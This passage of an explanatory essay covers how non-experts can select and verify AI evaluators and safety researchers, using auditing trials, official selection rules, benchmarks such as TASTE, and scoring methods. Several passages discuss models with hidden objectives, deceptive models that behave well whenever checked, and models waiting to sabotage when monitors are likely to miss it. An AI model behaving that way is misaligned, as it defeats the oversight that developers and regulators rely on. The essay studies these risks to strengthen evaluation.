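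Overlap can also help the manager decide whom to hire next. In the first example, the second tester added only five new flaws. A third tester who found eight flaws, only one of them already on the first tester's list, would add seven. If the flaws were equally serious, the third tester would be a better partner for the first.

### Who finds the flaws

Developers mostly describe the backgrounds of their red-teamers. When OpenAI recruited for its Red Teaming Network in 2023, it looked for experience in a relevant field, an interest in AI safety, no conflicts of interest, and a variety of countries and languages. More than 100 outside testers from 29 countries later examined its GPT-4o model. Variety should reduce the number of flaws that everyone misses, but none of these criteria shows that a person is good at finding flaws.

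A few red-teamers often do most of the work. In Anthropic's 2022 study *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 324 crowd workers made nearly 39,000 attempts to get harmful answers from AI models, and about 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attempts. The most active workers may not have been the most skilled.

Success can be concentrated among an even smaller share of red-teamers. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to defeat a model's safeguards in a challenge with eight levels. Four of the 339 participants passed every level. A company that picked ten participants at random would have had about an 11% chance of including at least one of those four, and would have needed to pick about 54 for a 50% chance.

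A company can therefore learn more by giving many people a short trial than by choosing a few from their CVs. Some will succeed by luck, so the company should give everyone who succeeds a second trial on a different model before relying on them.

### When an assurance is justified

A report of no serious flaws is stronger evidence when the tester was more likely to find one. Suppose half of all models like this one have a serious flaw. If the tester would find such a flaw 80% of the time, a report of no flaws lowers the probability that the model has one from 50% to 17%. If the tester would find it only 30% of the time, the probability falls only to 41%. The manager can estimate a tester's detection rate by planting flaws in test models and counting how many the tester finds. Some of the test models should have no planted flaw, so that the manager can also measure how often the tester raises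 a false alarm.

A novice can also check whether an evaluator ran enough tests to support their claim. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. An evaluator who saw no failures in 300 tests can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%, provided the tests resemble real use. If the evaluator reports a rate below one in 10,000, those tests don't support the claim, even if it is true.

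### Interests

An evaluator who knows how to find flaws may still have a reason not to report them. Goldman gives the example of an expert witness whom defense lawyers regularly hire. The witness needs a reputation for strong testimony to get more work, which may affect what they say even if they never consciously lie. An evaluator who hopes a developer will hire them again is in a similar position. Goldman adds that evidence about experts' interests is often among the easiest for a novice to get, though it helps less when the two experts being compared both have something to gain.

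Goldman cites cancer drug research in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies with company sponsors. The gap suggests how much a sponsor's interests could affect a study's conclusions. If both groups tested equally good drugs and the nonprofit studies were accurate, about a third of the company-funded studies without an unfavorable conclusion should have had one. The real share may be much smaller, because companies can choose which studies to fund.

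Conflicts of interest matter less for red-teamers, because the developer can check the flaws they report. A rival company's engineer might search harder than anyone, and the manager can use whatever they find, as long as someone else judges how serious it is. But anyone who gives an all-clear should have nothing to gain from it.

### The Gujarat trial

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether changing auditors' incentives would make them more honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential have had to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor.

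The state already had strict rules for auditors. Each team needed members with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and the regulator had to recertify it every two years. No audit firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. Even so, 29% of audits under the usual system falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit.

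Low audit prices were a warning sign. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

The trial covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

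- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The factories also polluted less, and those that had polluted most made the largest cuts. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. Better incentives therefore improved the work without anyone having to find better auditors.

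The trial can't show how much each part contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, a factory could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and repeating the readings would have less effect if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired.

Checkers can discourage cheating by repeating even a few of an auditor's readings. If each reading has an independent 20% chance of being repeated, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance that the checkers will repeat at least one of those ten.

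A regulator could apply the same system to AI by assigning evaluators to developers, paying them from a common fund and having a second team repeat a fifth of their tests. The system might work less well for AI than it did in Gujarat, where auditors and checkers used the same standard methods to measure the same pollutants. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes an OpenAI blueprint for federal regulation because the audits it proposes rely on evaluation methods that don't yet exist. If the two teams got different results, a regulator might not know whether one team had been dishonest or the method was unreliable.

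### Official selection rules

Governments and international bodies have begun to set rules for choosing AI experts. The table compares four of them.

| Role | Who chooses | Evidence of skill | Rule on interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Doctorate or equivalent experience, and scientific impact | No job or contract with an AI provider, and a public declaration of interests |
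| Evaluators under the EU code of practice | The developer | Expertise in the risk and experience of testing models | No financial, operational or management dependence on the developer |
| UN scientific panel | UN General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | "Outstanding expertise" | Full disclosure of conflicts |
| Evaluators under the proposed US SAFE AI Act | US government | Not described in the sponsors' announcement | Evaluators work for the government |

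The EU's 60-member scientific panel advises the Commission's AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose AI models, and can alert the office to serious risks. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required applicants to send a CV and a statement of motivation, and allowed them to add a public authority's statement about their expertise. Applicants also had to declare their current investments and any jobs, consulting work and research funding from the past five years. Past work for an AI company doesn't disqualify anyone, but the public can see it.

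These rules use credentials, appraisals and interests, but no tests or track records. The Commission could have asked applicants to forecast the results of AI evaluations due within a few months, then used their Brier scores to help choose among those who qualified.

The panel can still build a record now. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of members to support an alert about a model. If each member also wrote down a probability that the risk was real, the Commission could later see who had been right about the risks that were eventually confirmed or ruled out. Members already have urgent questions to work on. According to the Commission, the panel held a special meeting in October 2026 about incidents in which people lost control of AI models.

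The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) (2025) is voluntary, and its safety chapter covers only the developers of the most advanced models. Those who sign must have independent evaluators test their models for serious risks, unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. They can also go without independent evaluators if they search early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and still fail to appoint anyone qualified. In that case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

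The code has stronger rules on evaluators' access than on their selection. Developers must give evaluators adequate access to the model, including a version with few safeguards where appropriate, and can't record the evaluators' tests without permission. The code suggests that at least 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. A buyer can use that figure as a benchmark, as the researchers in Gujarat used the cost of an audit. If a developer paid for only three days of an evaluator's time, the evaluator probably left a lot out.

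For evaluation teams, the code lists signs of expertise such as a doctorate, three years of relevant work, or having designed a widely used evaluation method. Designing a method is the closest of these to evidence of performance, but someone can design a good method and still apply it badly. The code doesn't require evaluators to be tested on planted flaws, and it lets developers pick their evaluators, as factories in Gujarat picked their auditors. But evaluations must be reproducible, so a regulator could have a second team repeat some of them.

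The UN panel's 40 members summarize existing research and don't test models. Credentials are more useful for choosing people to summarize research than people to test models, because summarizing mainly requires knowing what a field has established. More than 2,600 people applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. They submitted a form and a résumé, and three UN bodies reviewed the candidates. The published criteria are expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and genders, and they don't include a test of accuracy.

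The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) allows at most two members of the same nationality or affiliation on the UN panel. Limiting shared affiliations should reduce shared errors. The EU panel limits how many members can share a nationality, but not how many can share an employer. The two panels aren't fully independent, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU one. If they reach the same conclusion, a government should give their agreement somewhat less weight than it would give two separate opinions.

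The UN's conflict-of-interest rules are looser than the EU's. Members must disclose conflicts, but only UN employees are barred from the panel, and some members come from the private sector. Governments can have interests too. Ukraine raised a possible conflict involving an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Readers can discount a member's opinion because of a disclosed conflict, but they must judge for themselves how much to discount it.

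In September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), asked US Senate leaders to require independent audits of AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress, none of which is law. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organizations.

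Celeste Maloy, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, says it "brings in an outside set of eyes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The announcement doesn't explain how the government would find capable evaluators. Evaluators employed by the government don't need to win a developer's business, but that doesn't show they are skilled. If Congress chose to use verification organizations instead, the results in Gujarat suggest that it should consider carefully who picks and pays them.

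Some developers will have to hire auditors before Congress decides. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Letting developers hire their own auditors risks repeating the problem in Gujarat, unless someone else sets the fees and repeats some of the tests.

### Closeness and independence

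The people who know a model best usually have ties to its developer. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that academic researchers often depend on companies for computing power. A regulator that rejected everyone with a past or present tie would have few experienced people to choose from.

The access evaluators have to a model can make a large difference to what they find. Anthropic's 2025 study *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and failed. This result is suggestive at best because only one team had such limited access, and it may have been less skilled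 or less lucky than the others.

Regulators may have to choose between an evaluator with better access to a model and one with more independence. Suppose an evaluator with close ties to the developer finds 80% of serious flaws but plays down a third of those, so that 53% reach the regulator. An independent evaluator with limited access finds 50% and reports them all, which is about as useful. An independent evaluator with full access would find and report 80%. A regulator may therefore gain more by requiring developers to give independent evaluators full access than by accepting evaluators with conflicts of interest.

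Giving more people full access to a model increases the risk that someone will leak its inner workings. The EU's code therefore requires evaluators to have information security procedures and to protect trade secrets. A developer could use these requirements as an excuse to reject a critical evaluator, so a regulator should be able to review such rejections.

Some things are known only to people who have worked at the company, such as which tests its staff skipped under deadline pressure. A regulator can interview current and former employees to learn these things without letting them decide whether the model is safe. A former employee may own shares in the company or resent it, so the evaluators should look for documents or test results that confirm what the employee says.

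Evaluators who work inside a company can also become close to the people they check. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. In their own trial, though, the same audit firms became more truthful when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent only about three days a year at each factory, while an evaluator inside an AI company might share an office with its engineers every day.

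Moving evaluators to a different company every two or three years would limit these ties, and so would banning them from taking a job with a developer soon after evaluating it. The ban might deter good candidates, who could earn far more in industry, so the government would probably have to pay them more. When an evaluator moves, the team loses some of its knowledge of the company's systems. If only one member of a three-person team moved each year, the other two could teach the newcomer how those systems work.

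## Choosing experts when no answer can be checked

Suppose the manager with the dead cell culture moves to a job deciding which AI safety research a company will fund. One researcher wants to look for signs of deception in a model's internal workings, and another wants to train models to report each other's misbehavior. Either plan might fail on future models, and by the time anyone finds out, it may be too late to switch. Nobody has a long track record on such questions, and in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants' accuracy on short-range questions was almost unrelated to their opinions about long-run risk. The manager would face a similar problem if a model designed a drug in a way that no available chemist could follow.

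### Can money buy expertise?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *What Money Cannot Buy* (2020) that people can't buy expertise they can't recognize. A large salary attracts real experts, but it also attracts people who are wrong, some of whom sincerely believe they know the answer. Wentworth applies the same argument to Jeff Bezos in *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*. There is probably some way to cure cancer in five years with a billion dollars, but even if somebody knows it, Bezos can't tell that person from the thousands of others who claim to know.

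A common reply is that checking is often easier than doing. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, relied on this idea in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), citing consumer products and academic research among his examples. Bezos couldn't design a cancer drug, but a clinical trial could show whether patients who take it live longer. He could offer a prize for a drug that passes the trial, without picking the right scientist in advance. But a prize doesn't help scientists who need money to do the research, so somebody would still have to choose whom to fund.

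Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that checking work is not generally easier than producing it. For example, a programmer can hide a flaw in a long program in a few minutes, but a colleague may need weeks to find it. A safety plan can be just as hard to check, because one overlooked problem may be enough to make it fail.

Some alignment research is easy to check. Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in models, such as deception, and measured each method with benchmarks. The agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers. A novice can compare methods like these by their scores without judging the people who proposed them. But *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) warns that flawed human judgment can let errors through on tasks that are hard to supervise.

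### The TASTE benchmark

When there is no result to measure, researchers often use experts' opinions as the standard. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. A model wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers independently scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

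The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, the "right" answer is the preference of one researcher who felt strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. The best AI model, Fable 5, chose the same proposal as that researcher 60% of the time. Other researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the first researcher agreed an estimated 77% of the time.

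The best model's result may be partly luck. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all of them had guessed independently, there would be about an even chance that the best would score at least 60%. But Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which is harder to explain by luck, so it must have got only about four of the other 18 pairs right. On those 18, models paid too much attention to how well each proposal answered the question, although they were instructed not to.

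A model that does well on other tests won't necessarily do well on TASTE. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored close to chance on TASTE.

The researchers could talk to a partner, which gave them an advantage over the models. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one of its authors accepted that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than *pairs* of researchers after a discussion. A reader objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes reading and discussing each proposal, and that the models had no web search. The researchers and the models might both do better with more time and information.

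### What expert labels prove

A model that scored 100% on TASTE would be very good at predicting what a confident safety researcher prefers. A company could use it to get quick feedback in the style of its own researchers, but the score wouldn't show that the preferred research would make AI safer.

How often researchers agree gives a rough idea of how accurate they could be. If one proposal in each pair is truly better and their errors are independent, two researchers who agree 77% of the time are each right about 87% of the time. But Baig and colleagues got 77% agreement by keeping only clear preferences. On proposals written for the same question, researchers agreed just 53% of the time before discussion, which would make each right about 62% of the time. If researchers share mistaken ideas about what makes good research, they could agree this often and be less accurate than these estimates.

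Discussion didn't increase the researchers' overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Among strongly confident researchers, agreement rose from 59% (of 76 comparisons) to 68% (of 65), but with so few comparisons, the increase could easily be due to chance.

Other tests of "research taste" use different substitutes for the right answer:

- Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compared models' proposals with the work that researchers went on to publish the next year.
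- *TastyBench* asked models to predict how quickly papers would gather citations, though its authors suspect that citations are a flawed measure.
- Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) took peer reviewers' soundness scores for 1,099 machine-learning proposals as the standard, and found that models tended to be too optimistic about the proposals.
- MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* examined a test that about 394 applicants to an AI safety fellowship took, and compared their scores with whether the fellowship's selection process ranked them.

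All four mostly measure what other researchers think or do. A field following a bad idea will publish and cite papers about it, and may also choose newcomers who like it. MATS could learn more by checking, a few years later, whether high-scoring applicants had produced results that others could reproduce.

Models do much better when a test measures results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts open-ended AI research problems and measured how much computing power their experiments needed to reach a given score. The best model needed less than half as much as the best human attempt. The difference may arise because models are worse at judging research that can't be measured, or because the opinions that TASTE uses as answers are a poor guide to good research. Nobody can tell how much each explanation contributes without a better standard.

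### Substitutes for the missing answer

A novice who has to choose someone anyway can use several methods, but each depends on an assumption that the novice can't fully test.

| Method | What the novice measures | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in tests | Accuracy on questions that only other people can answer | People who judge well beyond their own knowledge also judge well beyond everyone's |
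| Reciprocal scoring | How well someone predicts another group's forecasts | The other group's forecasts are close to the truth |
| The "surprisingly popular" rule | Which answer gets more votes than people expected | People who know the answer also know that others don't |
| Checkable parts | Accuracy on pieces of the judgment | The pieces cover everything important |
| Examining reasoning | How someone uses evidence and learns from mistakes | Good habits lead to good answers in this field |

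### Stand-in tests

In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called "sandwiching". Non-experts try to get good answers from a model that knows more than they do, and experts who know more than the model then score the results. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in if a model surpassed all human experts, except that the experts in the experiment can check their answers.

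Bowman and colleagues (2022) used this design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People who could question an unreliable chatbot answered difficult questions much more accurately than either the chatbot or people working alone. Many debate experiments worked similarly, with judges who couldn't read the story. The UK AI Security Institute's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* calls for better ways to assess AI on tasks that people lack the expertise, money or time to evaluate.

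The manager can use sandwiching to choose people as well as methods. Candidates who don't know chemistry could judge a model's answers to chemistry problems, using whatever tools they would have at work, and chemists could provide the answer key. The problems should vary in difficulty. Suppose one candidate correctly judges the answers to 90% of textbook problems and 60% of research problems, while another scores 80% and 75%. A test of mostly textbook problems would favor the first candidate, but the second is a better choice for supervising work that nobody understands, because the second candidate's accuracy falls less as the problems get harder.

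Somebody has solved every problem in such a test, and problems that nobody can solve may differ in more than difficulty. The model's mistakes in the test are also usually unintentional, while a deceptive model could behave well whenever an expert might check its work. The organizers can partly prepare for this by having a model argue for wrong answers and seeing which candidates it fools.

### Reciprocal scoring

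Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2021) proposed another method in *Reciprocal Scoring*. Two groups of skilled forecasters work separately on the same question, and each person's reward depends on how closely they predict the other group's median forecast. Because the groups can't communicate, the researchers hoped that forecasters would see the best estimate of the truth as the most obvious number for both groups to choose. In a test on questions whose answers later became known, these forecasters were about as accurate as forecasters rewarded for accuracy.

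Suppose two panels estimate the chance that a model would sabotage safety research if it expected nobody to notice. One member of the first panel predicts 10% and another predicts 30%. The second panel's median is 12%, so the two members' squared errors against it are 0.0004 and 0.0324, and the member who predicted 10% gets the larger reward.

The member who said 30% may have noticed a danger that everyone else missed. They would still get a lower reward under reciprocal scoring, much as they would get a lower rank if people were ranked by how often they agree with others. If they had known that the other panel would say about 12%, they would have earned more by keeping the warning to themselves. The manager should therefore also ask for each person's own estimate, without letting it affect their reward, and look closely at the reasons of anyone who expects the others to disagree with them.

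### The "surprisingly popular" rule

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a voting rule based on this kind of expected disagreement. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The rule chooses the answer that gets more votes than people predicted on average, even if another answer gets the most votes.

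Suppose the manager asks many safety researchers whether a safeguard will still work on a more capable model. 90% of them say yes if it will work, and 60% say yes if it won't, because the flaw is subtle. The researchers know both percentages, and before studying the safeguard, they think it is equally likely to work or fail.

A researcher who says yes should think there is a 60% chance that the safeguard will work (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6)), and expect 78% of the others to say yes (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60%). A researcher who says no should think there is a 20% chance that it will work, and expect 66% of the others to say yes.

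| | Votes for "yes" | Average prediction | Surprisingly popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguard will work | 90% | 77% | Yes |
| The safeguard will fail | 60% | 73% | No |

The majority says yes in both rows, but the rule gives the right answer in both. It works because both groups predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%, so the actual yes vote is higher than predicted if the safeguard works and lower if it doesn't.

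An earlier method of Prelec's, the "Bayesian truth serum", can use the same figures to score people. Each answer earns the logarithm of the ratio of its actual vote share to its predicted share. In the second row, "no" scores ln(0.40 / 0.27), or about 0.4, and "yes" scores ln(0.60 / 0.73), or about −0.2. People who often notice flaws that others miss would earn a high average over many questions, without anyone needing an answer key.

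Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on questions about US state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* describes later studies of sports and elections, in which the rule had only a slight advantage, and only with people whose expertise the researchers had measured.

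The rule can't help if nobody has noticed the flaw, and a stubborn minority can also make it give the wrong answer. Suppose 20% of researchers believe no safeguard ever works. They correctly predict that 20% will say no, while everyone else predicts 5%. The average prediction is 8%, which is below the actual 20%, so "no" is surprisingly popular whether or not the safeguard works. Opinions about AI risk may often follow this pattern, so a novice should check whether the same people say no to every safeguard.

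### Breaking a judgment into checkable parts

A judgment that nobody can check often includes claims that somebody can. The discussions between researchers in TASTE show how far this might go. Baig and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement:

| Cause of disagreement | Share | Could a novice settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| One person misread the proposal | 17% | Yes, by pointing to the text |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Yes, by having the writer clarify it |
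| One person didn't know about earlier work | 9% | Often, by asking for the paper |
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalize | 23% | Sometimes, with an experiment |
| Different views about importance, novelty or practicality | 21% | Rarely |
| Unclear how far the proposal answers the question | 5% | Sometimes, with clearer instructions |
| Other | 19% | It depends |

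About a third of the disagreements (the first three rows) came from problems the manager could probably fix without knowing the field. Candidates who often misread proposals or miss important papers are also poor choices, even if nobody can say which proposals are best.

OpenAI tested a similar idea in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). Labelers judged a model's summaries of short passages, and then its summaries of those summaries, so they could help train it without reading the whole book. About 5% of the finished summaries were as good as human-written ones. Many others read more like lists of events than coherent accounts, which suggests that a summary can be poor even when labelers have approved every part of it.

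How the parts of a judgment combine matters in safety judgments too. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model will attempt sabotage, a 20% chance that the monitoring software will miss an attempt, and a 50% chance that staff will then miss it too. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance of undetected sabotage. The manager can check the 20% estimate by planting attempts. If the software misses 60% of them, the chance of undetected sabotage rises to 3%, and the manager learns that the evaluator was too optimistic about monitoring.

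But planted attempts may be easier to catch than real ones. A harmful model might wait until the software and the staff were both likely to miss the attempt. If each had a 90% chance of missing it, the answer would be about 8%. The manager should therefore ask another specialist what the breakdown leaves out, and whether one part failing would make the others more likely to fail.

### How an expert reasons and learns

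If the manager can't score a candidate's conclusions, they can still check whether the candidate uses evidence consistently. Before showing a new result, the manager asks how likely the result would be if the candidate's theory were true and how likely if it were false. Suppose a candidate thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is hiding an ability. They say a certain test result would have an 80% chance of appearing if it is, and a 20% chance if it isn't. If the result appears, their estimate should rise to 50%:

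(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5

A candidate who stays at 20% or jumps to 95% isn't following their own reasoning, and the manager can see this without knowing anything about AI. The manager should let the candidate explain, because the result may have included something the question didn't mention. Passing this check is weak evidence of reliability, since someone can update consistently from badly mistaken assumptions.

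Judging experts by their results also seems more useful than judging them by their reasoning when both are available. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to be held accountable for their accuracy, their reasoning, both or neither during a ten-month tournament. Those held accountable only for their accuracy became more accurate than those held accountable only for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. People who know that someone is judging their reasoning may learn to make it look good.

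The manager can use old research proposals to test whether candidates learn from their mistakes. They could collect proposals whose results are now known but hard to look up, remove the names, and ask candidates for the probability that each one worked, sharing the results after each round. One candidate's Brier score might improve from 0.30 to 0.18 over four rounds, while another's stays at 0.24. Both could average 0.24, but the first seems to be learning. If scores on single proposals have a standard deviation of 0.25, each round would need about 35 proposals for an improvement of this size to equal two standard errors. The manager may struggle to find that many, especially in a field as young as AI safety.
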